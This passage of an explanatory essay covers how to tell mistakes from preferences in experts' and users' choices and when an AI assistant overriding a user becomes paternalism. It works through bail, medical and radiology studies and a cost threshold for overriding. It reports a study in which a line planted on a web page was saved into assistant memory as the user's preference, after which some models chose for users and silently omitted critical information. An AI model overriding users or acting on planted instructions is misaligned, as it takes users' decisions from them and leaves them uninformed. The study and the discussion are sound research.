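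If every recorded characteristic may affect priorities, each group can have its own threshold, and almost any pattern of choices can be explained without errors. Every pattern can be explained that way if nothing limits what the missing outcomes could have been, because the expert might have perfect private information. So even with outcome data, an analyst can't find errors without an assumption about values, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

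Rambachan suggests choosing the assumption by following earlier research, by asking which characteristics should not matter under law or custom, or by trying several assumptions and reporting how the results change. *Triage Score* (2026) similarly reports results from a Utah experiment on pretrial decisions under a range of assumed priorities. If the assumption is based on the law, a failed test may reflect a forbidden preference rather than a bad prediction, as when a judge secretly favours married defendants although the law forbids it.

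### New York's bail judges

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's system, they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges worked shifts on a rotating calendar, and lawyers had little influence over which judge heard a case, so judges working in the same court at similar times saw similar defendants.

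The analysis covered the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. The full sample of about 569,000 cases from 265 judges contained 134,062 combinations of defendant characteristics, with about four cases each, too few to compare. Rambachan therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort cases into ten risk levels. A judge failed the test if the defendants they released at one level missed court more often than those they detained at a lower level possibly could have. The upper limit for the detained defendants came from the records of more lenient judges.

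| What a judge's priorities could depend on | Judges who failed | Judges who failed a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 56% | 32% |

With 25 judges and the usual 5% standard, one or two could fail by chance, which the stricter test corrects for. Even the lowest figure, 20%, means five of the 25 judges made decisions that no allowed priorities could justify. The higher figures in the last row are surprising, because letting priorities depend on more characteristics should in principle make decisions easier to justify. The likely reason is that the model sorted defendants by risk separately within each category, which can reveal mismatches that don't show up in broader groups.

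The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. Their worst mismatches all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and their decisions about everyone in between passed. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) also estimated how widespread the problem was among judges who failed the ordinary test. If priorities could depend on race and age, the groups that had to be set aside before the remaining decisions could be justified contained about 31% of the median judge's cases, though not all the decisions in those groups were necessarily wrong.

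#### Mercy or misprediction

A judge's decisions can look mistaken because the judge predicts badly or because the analyst has misunderstood the judge's priorities. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but the data don't record. A single parent might be more likely to miss a hearing, and a judge might also be more reluctant to jail one. A judge who released many single parents out of mercy would appear to underestimate their risk, even if the judge had predicted it perfectly.

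Different priorities among missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime can't fully explain the results. At least 20% of judges still failed when the researchers allowed for them weighing each one separately. But an analysis of recorded characteristics can't rule out the influence of every unrecorded one, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that decisions to release or jail convicts often involve more than the risk of reoffending. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the figures may not describe its judges today.

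The results are more useful for deciding where to help than for grading judges. Rambachan simulated having an algorithm decide in place of the judges who failed, and scored the results on missed court dates and unnecessary detentions. When the algorithm decided only the safest and riskiest cases, it never lowered the worst-case score, however the two harms were weighted, and sometimes raised it by 20%. But when it decided every case, it lowered the score by up to 25% under some weights. In the middle cases, the judges' private information may have helped more than the algorithm's consistency. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that full automation is always best in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An assistant should likewise limit its corrections to the kinds of choice where it has evidence of error.

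### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained an algorithm to predict, from information available on arrival, whether testing a patient would lead to treatment for a blocked artery. They used it to find groups of patients about whom doctors might have been wrong, then checked what happened to those patients rather than assuming the algorithm was right.

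Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits. The tests cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life they saved, which is within the usual limit of $150,000. But they cost $46,017 per life-year for the highest-risk fifth of tested patients and $1.35 million for the lowest-risk fifth, and 62% of tests exceeded the limit.

Over-testing doesn't show that doctors misjudge risk, because they may earn money from tests or be especially afraid of missing a heart attack. Either would lower their threshold for testing. But a doctor with a low threshold should still test the riskiest patients, and this hospital's doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. Among untested patients in the top tenth of the risk scale, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that rate is above 2%.

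#### What the doctors knew

The doctors had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Adding to the algorithm patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore relied on actual outcomes. If the doctors had not tested these patients because they could see the patients were healthy, few of those patients would have had heart problems in the following month.

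Doctors might also have recognized the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment. In that case they should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and helps guide other care. Yet among high-risk patients who had neither a heart-attack test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. The high-risk untested patients averaged 58.5 years old, close to the tested patients' average of 57.8 and ten years younger than those with a known reason to avoid treatment.

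The best evidence comes from comparing shifts, some of which tested more patients than others for reasons that seem to have had little to do with who came in. Being seen on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to the average patient's survival, but it reduced the highest-risk patients' chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or a third. This suggests that at least some of the skipped tests would have helped, but the comparison can't show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would have tested.

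#### Two consistent doctors can look like one inconsistent doctor

The main results combine decisions by the hospital's doctors, so apparent mistakes could instead reflect different thresholds for testing. Suppose one doctor tests every patient whose risk is above 1% and another tests only those above 15%. Together they will test some patients with a 2% risk and skip some with a 10% risk, although neither doctor has misjudged any risk. Rambachan avoids this problem by analyzing each judge's decisions separately.

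Doctors also seem to pay too much attention to obvious symptoms and miss many small clues. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk, which different thresholds wouldn't explain. A simple model using 49 variables predicted the doctors' decisions best, while the best comparable model of actual risk used 224. Some doctors might order tests to reassure frightened patients with chest pain, which would be a priority and not an error, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't test so many patients in real danger.

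### Radiologists who see less clearly

An expert can make worse decisions than a colleague without misunderstanding anything or having different priorities. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended mostly on who was available. The researchers counted pneumonia as missed if a patient went home without a diagnosis and returned with one within ten days.

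Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in their priorities, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer, so they also differ in skill, meaning how well they can tell sick patients from healthy ones. A patient's chance of having pneumonia missed was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

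Chan and colleagues then fitted a model that separated skill from priorities. On average, radiologists treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, so they should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/7.71, or 13%. Suppose 15 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist who can identify those 15 should diagnose only them. One who can't tell the 100 patients apart sees a 15% risk in each, and should diagnose all of them. The 85 unnecessary diagnoses come from a lack of skill, not from different priorities or poor reasoning.

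In Bernheim and colleagues' terms, the less skilled radiologist's choices are improvable by someone who reads X-rays better, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. Telling this radiologist to diagnose fewer patients could do harm, because some of the patients who then went undiagnosed would have pneumonia. Better training or a second opinion would help more. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

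Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that the emergency doctors in their model think their predictions are correct, while the radiologists in Chan and colleagues' model know how unreliable their readings are and allow for it. Two experts can therefore be equally inaccurate while only one makes an error of judgement. To tell them apart, an assistant would need to know how confident each expert was, as well as how often each was right.

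The radiology study's main weakness is that its estimates of skill and priorities depend on its model. Rambachan cites the study as an example of research that assumes a particular statistical form for what experts see, and a different form could give a different split between skill and priorities. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more doesn't depend on that model, but it does depend on radiologists receiving similar patients. Chan and colleagues found small differences between the patients of radiologists who diagnosed more and those who diagnosed less, but got similar results at hospitals where the differences were negligible.

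### Ordinary users have no caseload

Little of this applies directly to the user who keeps declining the 4% account. Rambachan's test detects errors in predicting an outcome that everyone agrees matters, such as whether a defendant comes to court. The user's $400 of interest is easy to predict, but the assistant doesn't know how much they value it compared with ready cash or an afternoon free of paperwork, and no later event will show this. If the assistant judged the choice by interest earned, it would be assuming that the user cares more about the interest than about the cash or the free time.

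Experts also act on behalf of others, so a court or hospital can tell them which considerations should count. Nobody has that authority over what users do with their own savings. A judge should not act on a dislike of a defendant's haircut, but a user may refuse a bank because they dislike its logo.

An assistant judging a user's savings decision also lacks a comparison group. New York's court calendar assigned similar defendants to different judges, and each of the 25 judges decided at least 5,000 cases, but only the user makes their own savings decision. The assistant could look at other users with the same balance, but they may have different debts, dependants and worries, so their choices are weak evidence of what would have happened if this user had chosen differently.

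Some of a user's choices do depend on predictions that can be checked against what happens. Suppose a user keeps $10,000 for emergencies in an instant-access account and hasn't touched it for ten years. They keep their holiday money in a one-year account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal, and have paid that penalty in six of those years. As with the doctor's two patients, no single threshold for the chance of needing the money early explains both decisions.

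But this isn't good evidence of an error. Running out of money in an emergency is much worse than postponing a holiday, so it makes sense to lock up emergency money only if the chance of needing it is very small. The assistant could call the pattern a mistake only if it assumed that both shortfalls matter equally, which most people would reject. That assumption would be much more reasonable if both accounts held holiday money. The assistant could then show the user the record of withdrawals and ask whether they had the two accounts the wrong way round.

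## When calling a choice a mistake becomes paternalism

Suppose the assistant has good evidence that the user is wrong to keep declining the 4% account. It still needs a reason to do anything about it. The argument for correcting the choice has four premises:

1. The user has a true preference about the money, and the refusal fails to express it.
2. An observer can find out what that preference is.
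3. Acting on it would leave the user better off by the user's own lights.
4. The observer may act on it without the user's consent.

An assistant that moved the money on these grounds would be acting *paternalistically*, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Calling the choice a mistake makes this easier to accept. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The chocolate really is pleasant, and the child has no reason to refuse it that a two-year-old could understand, so the parent is overruling the child rather than correcting a mistake. A policymaker who does the same thing but claims that people are failing by their own standards seems to be helping them.

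### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent who knows what it wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Psychologists have studied this interference in detail, but nobody has found evidence of the rational agent.

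Inconsistent choices don't show what a person would want if they reasoned without error. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungry, whatever time the snack would arrive. Being hungry when choosing is a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar to an apple for next week, but that doesn't show that the apple is the right choice.

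The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudging" people towards better choices, suggest that the better choice is the one people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe eats at a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. Infante and colleagues ask whether the display would still affect what SuperReasoner eats.

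SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is in front without reasoning badly or losing self-control. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

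The statistician Leonard Savage once reversed one of his own preferences because he judged it an error. In a version of the Allais paradox, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, decided he wouldn't, and reversed his second preference. Infante and colleagues reply that he had merely added a third choice and used it to decide between the other two. Someone who reflected in a different order might have reversed the first preference instead.

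They don't think mistakes are always so hard to identify. If several suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, we can safely assume customers want to pay less. Overpaying is then a dominated choice, unlike refusing a 4% account at another bank.

Infante and colleagues also accept that someone may have to act on inconsistent evidence, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They call this *regularisation* and compare it to recording one home address for someone who has two. An assistant could settle on a figure for how much its user dislikes paperwork in the same way, but it would be wrong to then tell the user, "You actually want the 4% account."

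### Mistakes without a hidden preference

Robert Sugden extended this critique in his book *The Community of Advantage*, which proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers the criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative has its own limitations.

Bernheim's definition of a mistake is a good answer to the inner-agent critique because it identifies mistakes by a misunderstanding rather than by a true preference. If the user accepts the 4% account after learning that it doesn't lock money away, we can call the earlier refusal a mistake by comparing two choices made by the same ordinary person.

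*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) describes a distinction from Bernheim that supports this approach. *Direct judgments* are about what people value for its own sake, and *indirect judgments* are about how to get it. Evidence of bias gives us reason to question indirect judgments, but Bernheim thinks an objection to a direct judgment is only a difference of opinion about what makes a good life.

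Sunstein objects that the line between means and ends depends on how broadly we describe a person's goals. Someone who picks an apple may value apples, or may want a good snack, a good afternoon or a good life. If a good life is the only thing a person wants for its own sake, everything else is a means to it, and an outsider may correct all of it. The savings user might keep cash at hand for emergencies. If the 4% account also allows instant withdrawals, the assistant can point that out. But if the user likes knowing that the money is there, the assistant has nothing to correct.

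An assistant can correct a user's misunderstanding without assuming that the user has a true preference. It needs that assumption to decide between two choices that a fully informed user makes on different days or in response to different wording, and Infante and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a true preference always exists.

### What an observer would have to know

Even if people have true preferences, outsiders may be unable to discover them. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, adapt an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning. Hayek argued that planners can't gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Rizzo and Whitman argue that a policymaker who wants to improve people's choices by their own standards would need to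 know:

- what their true preferences are;
- how strong each of their biases is;
- what they already do to counteract those biases, and how a policy would affect this;
- how their biases interact;
- whether outside help would weaken their self-control;
- how all of this varies from person to person.

Differences between people are less of a problem for an assistant than for a government, because an assistant serves one user at a time, can see years of that user's transactions and can ask questions. The other difficulties apply to both.

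People who discount hyperbolically, for example, plan to wait for a larger sum, then take a smaller one when it becomes available. Always using the patient discount rate behind their plans would make them consistent, but so would always using the impatient rate they act on. Economists usually treat the patient rate as correct, but Rizzo and Whitman see no basis for this. They add that people's discount rates change gradually with the length of the delay, so there are far more than two to choose from.

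The moment of choice can bring better information, as it may for the woman who asks for anaesthetic during labour. This weakens a common defence of the patient rate, which is that people make plans calmly and abandon them in the heat of the moment. Rizzo and Whitman also cite research which found that guilt about indulgence fades over the years, while regret about missed pleasures grows. To say that the procrastinator in the earlier example gave everything after today half its "proper" weight is to assume that the patient plan is right.

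People may already be managing their own weaknesses in ways an outsider doesn't recognize. A worker who tends to drink away his wages might take a longer route home to avoid the bar, or ask his employer to pay him by bank transfer. Similarly, a user might keep $10,000 in an old account because it has no card, so the money is hard to spend. An assistant that moved the money somewhere more convenient could earn the user $400 in interest but cost them much more in impulse purchases.

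Asking people what they want helps only up to a point. Rizzo and Whitman note that people can say "I want to save more" without giving anything up, so saying it doesn't show that they would give anything up to save. Rizzo and Whitman prefer to offer people more ways of controlling themselves and see which ones they adopt.

Rizzo and Whitman also cite a study by Joel Waldfogel, which found that people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts from friends and family. The buyers may have rated their purchases higher to justify them, but most of the items were things like sweaters and books, whose value soon becomes clear. Rizzo and Whitman argue that if friends and relatives choose worse than the person does, officials are unlikely to do better.

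This evidence is suggestive, but it applies better to choosing clothes than to choosing savings accounts. People know their own taste in clothes, but many know less about interest rates than a competent adviser does. In Waldfogel's study, partners and possibly grandparents were exceptions, and an assistant that has worked with someone for years may know them better than most friends do. The law review article *Expert Paternalism* argues that experts make better decisions than laypeople even when both have similar biases. Sunstein has suggested that behavioural policy can now plausibly overcome the knowledge problem, but Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*. An assistant could well know more than its user about the 4% account but less about why the user wants the cash.

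### Choosing for other people

People who don't know what someone else wants tend to assume that person shares their tastes. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today and €12 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. The people setting the menu could remove options, or leave them all available and send advice. Their pay didn't depend on their decision.

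People who could restrict others' options removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one only 5.1% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. Those who did generally believed they were helping.

Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that immediate rewards tempt people into choices they would otherwise reject. If people had restricted others' choices for that reason, they should have intervened less when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, because no reward was then immediate. Instead, people imposed slightly more patience, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

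Ambuehl and colleagues also compared the restrictions people imposed with what those people chose for themselves. Patient people imposed more patience on others. If people had been protecting others from a weakness they recognized in themselves, the impatient ones would have done so instead. People also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, so the stricter ones underestimated how often they would be overruling someone.

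More encouragingly, people took participants' wishes into account when they knew them. They imposed considerably more patience on participants who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient.

Assistants often learn what counts as a mistake from examples that people supply. A patient person may sincerely label every impatient choice an error. An assistant trained on those labels could impose that person's preference for saving on millions of users while appearing to apply a neutral standard.

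### Learning from informed, active choosers

Sunstein thinks we can make progress without finding anyone's hidden preferences. He proposes that outsiders presume that people who are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias are the best judges of their own well-being. He would apply this by looking at what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively rather than by default, when they are free of biases such as excessive optimism, and when they consider every relevant aspect of the decision.

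A car buyer might choose a petrol model over a hybrid that would save a lot of money on fuel, perhaps because they prefer something else about the petrol car or because they ignored the cost of fuel. To find out which, researchers can give similar buyers clear information about fuel costs and see what they choose. An assistant could do the same with savers. If 80% of those who read a clear explanation and answer choose the 4% account, many of those who never answered would probably want it too.

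The most useful things for an assistant to check are whether people are informed and whether they choose actively, because it can check both without first deciding what people should want. To check whether someone is too impatient, it would have to know how much impatience is too much, and Rizzo and Whitman say nobody knows that.

Even good evidence about informed savers doesn't describe the other 20%. The savings user has already declined several times, which makes them more likely than average to be in that group. John Stuart Mill argued that a generalization about people may be wrong, and that even a correct one may not fit a particular person.

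The presumption also helps keep an assistant from judging people's lives by a single measure. Sunstein describes a professional tennis player who no longer finds the game much fun but wants to see how good she can get. An assistant that maximized her enjoyment would tell her to quit. An assistant that maximized the interest the savings user earned would make the same kind of error if that user cared more about something else.

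Sunstein allows exceptions for choices that lead to a bad life by any reasonable account, but thinks the range of good lives is very wide. Most people with $10,000 to spare could forgo $400 a year and easily still live a good life.

### Consent

Even if the user is making a mistake and would be better off if the assistant moved the money, the assistant may have no right to move it. Sunstein quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about the self-respect people invest in their own choices, including misguided ones. On this view, overruling someone wrongs them even when it makes them richer.

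The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raise a related objection. They distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations, from methods that weaken that control by exploiting flaws in how people decide, such as inattention. Infante and colleagues think this objection also relies on the idea of an inner rational agent, because it treats a person's ordinary psychology as an outside force. An assistant can respect the user's control without settling that dispute by doing what the user has authorized.

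Whether an act is acceptable can depend on consent. Sunstein calls GPS navigation a form of "means paternalism" because it helps people reach a destination they chose. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* presents the objection that people nearly always adopt GPS for themselves, and asks whether consulting a map would count as paternalism too. The disagreement is partly about words, but there is a real difference between choosing to turn on navigation and being in a car that overrides your steering.

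*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. It argues that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, but acknowledges that this could become paternalism. Its solution is to let users and communities decide what the system aims for. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may want one that holds them to their long-term goals. The paper uses "consented guidance" for cases where users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with those goals, and "technocratic imposition" for cases where someone else sets or enforces the goals. This is a proposal by individual researchers and doesn't commit the companies to building their models this way.

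Consent given in advance can conflict with a later refusal. Suppose the user says in January, "Move my spare cash whenever you find a better rate," and in June declines a transfer. The user may have been thinking more calmly in January, or may need the cash in June for a tax bill. The simplest rule is that the user can withdraw consent at any time, so the assistant doesn't make the transfer. A user who expects to waver could tell the assistant in advance how to handle a refusal, for example to ask once more the next day.

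### Four ways to respond

An assistant that suspects an error can inform the user, ask a question, set a default that the user can reverse, or override the choice. Some of these responses rely on the four premises much more than others do.

*Informing* means giving the user a relevant fact, such as the $400 a year that the 4% account would pay. The assistant doesn't have to know what the user wants, because the user decides what to do with the fact. Informing isn't completely neutral, since the assistant chooses which facts to mention and how to word them. For example, "You lost another $33 this month" is true but worded to sting.

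*Asking* the user why they are declining is the best response when the assistant can't tell whether they have misunderstood the account or need the cash. The answer may be incomplete, but it can reveal a reason that isn't in the transaction records.

*Setting a reversible default* means deciding what happens if the user does nothing. The assistant might say that it will move the money on Friday unless the user objects, and can move it back at any time. This suits people who have never answered. It is harder to justify for the savings user, who has already declined several times, because the assistant would be giving one missed message more weight than those refusals.

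*Overriding* means moving the money even though the user has refused. It relies on all four premises.

### How likely an error has to be

The assistant will rarely be certain that a choice is an error, so it needs to know how much doubt each response can tolerate. Let p be the probability that the refusal was an error. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains g if the refusal was an error and costs c if it wasn't. The average gain from acting is

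p × g − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when

p > c / (g + c)

The table gives invented figures for the savings example, in dollars.

| Response | Gain if the refusal was an error, g | Cost if it wasn't, c | Acting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a reminder | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Asking why | 150 | 10 | 6% |
| Moving the money unless the user objects | 400 | 129 | 24% |
| Moving the money unasked | 400 | 1,200 | 75% |

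A reminder might correct a quarter of mistaken refusals, gaining each of those users $400, and slightly annoy everyone else. A question takes more effort to answer but may uncover a misunderstanding that a reminder wouldn't. Transferring the money without asking gains the user $400 if they were wrong to refuse. But a user who needed the cash might miss a payment, incur penalties and have to borrow, at a total cost of $1,200.

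The figure for the default assumes that 90% of users who don't want the transfer notice in time and stop it, at a cost of $10 in trouble, while the other 10% lose $1,200. That makes the average cost $129. If only half notice, the average cost rises to $605 and the threshold rises to 60%. People who ignore their messages benefit most from a default, but they are also the least likely to notice one that harms them. An assistant should therefore confirm that a user has seen the notice before relying on their silence.

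Passing the threshold shows only that acting is better than doing nothing. If p is 80%, the unasked transfer gains $80 on average, but asking why gains $118. The default gains even more, because with these figures it brings the same benefit as the unasked transfer at a lower cost. Overriding does better than a default only when a mistaken user would object to the transfer and stop it. By this reckoning, overriding is most useful when the user is actively saying no, which is also when it is hardest to defend.

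### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires values for p, g and c. The usual signs of error are too unreliable to give a precise value for p. If the assistant measures g and c only in interest and penalties, it has already assumed that the user doesn't care about anything else, such as being able to see the cash in a familiar account.

Autonomy can be added as a further cost. Suppose being overruled is as bad for the user as losing a dollars, whether or not the refusal was an error. Acting then pays when

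p > (c + a) / (g + c)

Valuing the user's autonomy at $100 raises the threshold for the unasked transfer from 75% to 81%. At $400 the threshold reaches 100%, so even certainty that the user is wrong wouldn't justify moving the money. Someone who shares Waldron's concern might object to putting a dollar value on autonomy at all, and forbid unauthorized transfers whatever the probability of error.

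The formula also allows large gains for some users to outweigh losses for others. If an assistant moved the savings of a million people whose refusals each had an 80% chance of being errors, they would gain an average of $80 each, but about 200,000 of them would lose $1,200 each.

Small pressures are easy to underestimate because each one passes the test on its own. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user is declining by mistake, and that each reminder has a 25% chance of correcting the mistake if there is one. Each refusal makes a mistake less likely, but the probability stays above the 5% threshold until the user has refused eight reminders, so the formula would justify all eight. This assumes that the eighth reminder is no more annoying than the first, and that nobody accepts just to make the reminders stop. Both assumptions are doubtful, so an assistant should count the whole series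 as one intervention and limit its length in advance.

Repeated reminders may also change what the user wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people often form preferences as they choose, and that asking about a preference can help shape it. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. A user who gives in to the eighth reminder may therefore be happy with the 4% account a year later. That wouldn't prove the earlier refusals were errors, because the assistant may have helped create the user's preference for the account.

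Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern both whether a system satisfies people's preferences and how it influences those preferences over time. This usefully adds to the threshold, which treats the user's values as fixed, but it brings back the question of who decides which changes are good. Some users who become more interested in saving might welcome the change, while others might wish the assistant had left them alone.

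Rizzo and Whitman warn that people may make less effort to control themselves when someone else does it for them. A user who relies on the assistant to catch every financial mistake may stop checking their accounts, and would then be worse off if the assistant missed one.

### Assistants that decide for the user

An assistant can take a decision away from its user without judging that the user has made a mistake. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) tested how notes stored in an assistant's memory affect its advice. The study included 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. A good answer would explain the trade-off, and two AI judges checked whether each answer picked an option without doing so.

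When the memory held only basic facts about the user, the five models tested decided for the user in 0% to 3% of answers. Cahyono then added a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". In a third condition, the user asked the model to summarize a web page containing an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time.

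| Model | Decided for the user, with a stored preference for short answers | Decided for the user, after reading the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

Each figure is based on 40 answers, so 3% is a single answer. In one case, a user with two young children asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh. With the user's preference for short answers in memory, Gemini told them to take the train because it was better for their carbon footprint and usually easier with children. The user had not asked Gemini to decide how much their carbon footprint should matter.

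The same notes made it harder for users to decide for themselves. Across all 100 questions, the stored preference for short answers raised the share of Gemini's answers that left out critical information from 16% to 64%. Among the five models, between 78% and 96% of the answers with such omissions gave no sign that anything was missing. An assistant that tries to respect its user by only informing them can therefore fail to inform them without either of them noticing.

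Some of this is avoidable. Claude Haiku never saved the planted line, and GPT-6 Luna never saved the instruction to omit warnings. Cahyono also tried a two-step method. Before seeing the user's profile, each model listed the points the user had to know. It then wrote a short answer that included them. In a test where the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity, and the user also asked the model to keep things simple, this method cut the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to 0% for Haiku and from 35% to 5% for Gemini.

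The study used five inexpensive models. AI systems wrote and checked the questions, and one non-expert human reviewed them. The study didn't show that users would make worse choices. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans 20% to 23% of the time regardless of what was in the memory, perhaps because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. It's unknown whether people would do the same.

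## How an assistant's judgement could be validated

Engineers usually test a model by checking how well it predicts data it hasn't seen. This test can't show whether an assistant is right to label some choices as errors, because an assistant with the wrong labels can still predict accurately. Suppose an assistant has studied 1,000 users who keep declining the 4% account. It labels 400 of them as mistaken and 600 as having a genuine preference, and predicts that all 1,000 will decline next month. If 950 do, its prediction is 95% accurate, and it would be just as accurate with all the labels swapped. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching more choices wouldn't show which labels are right.

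### Good predictions of puzzling choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what someone wants. In the study, 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With no information about the person, the model predicted 65%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose.

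The instructions did worse mainly because people had trouble writing them. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their earlier choices, an agent using that description predicted 73%.

Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who departed most from *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of choice under risk, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four departures per person of the kind found in the Allais paradox. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each departure was associated with a drop in accuracy of 2.6 percentage points for the agent that saw choices and 4.1 points for the agent that saw instructions.

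Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which show in their choices but are hard to put into words. But they could also be making systematic mistakes. They would leave those out of their instructions, since nobody asks an agent to misjudge probabilities for them. An agent should copy the departures if they are preferences and avoid them if they are mistakes.

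Predictive accuracy can't show whether a person's departures from expected utility are mistakes or preferences. The researchers also fitted a formula that combines expected utility with random error, and so treats every departure as a mistake. It predicted 75% of the new choices. They got similar results from prospect theory, which can treat the same departures as a stable part of how a person weighs risks. If the departures were mistakes, scoring by accuracy would even penalize good advice, because an agent that avoided them would match fewer of the person's choices than an agent that repeated them.

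When an agent had both a person's choices and their instructions, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A developer who picks one model over the other is therefore partly deciding whether users' instructions or their choices count for more.

### Asking people what they want

People's own accounts of their preferences aren't a reliable standard either. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work which of two imaginary emails they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Each person made 15 comparisons and then ranked the four factors by importance.

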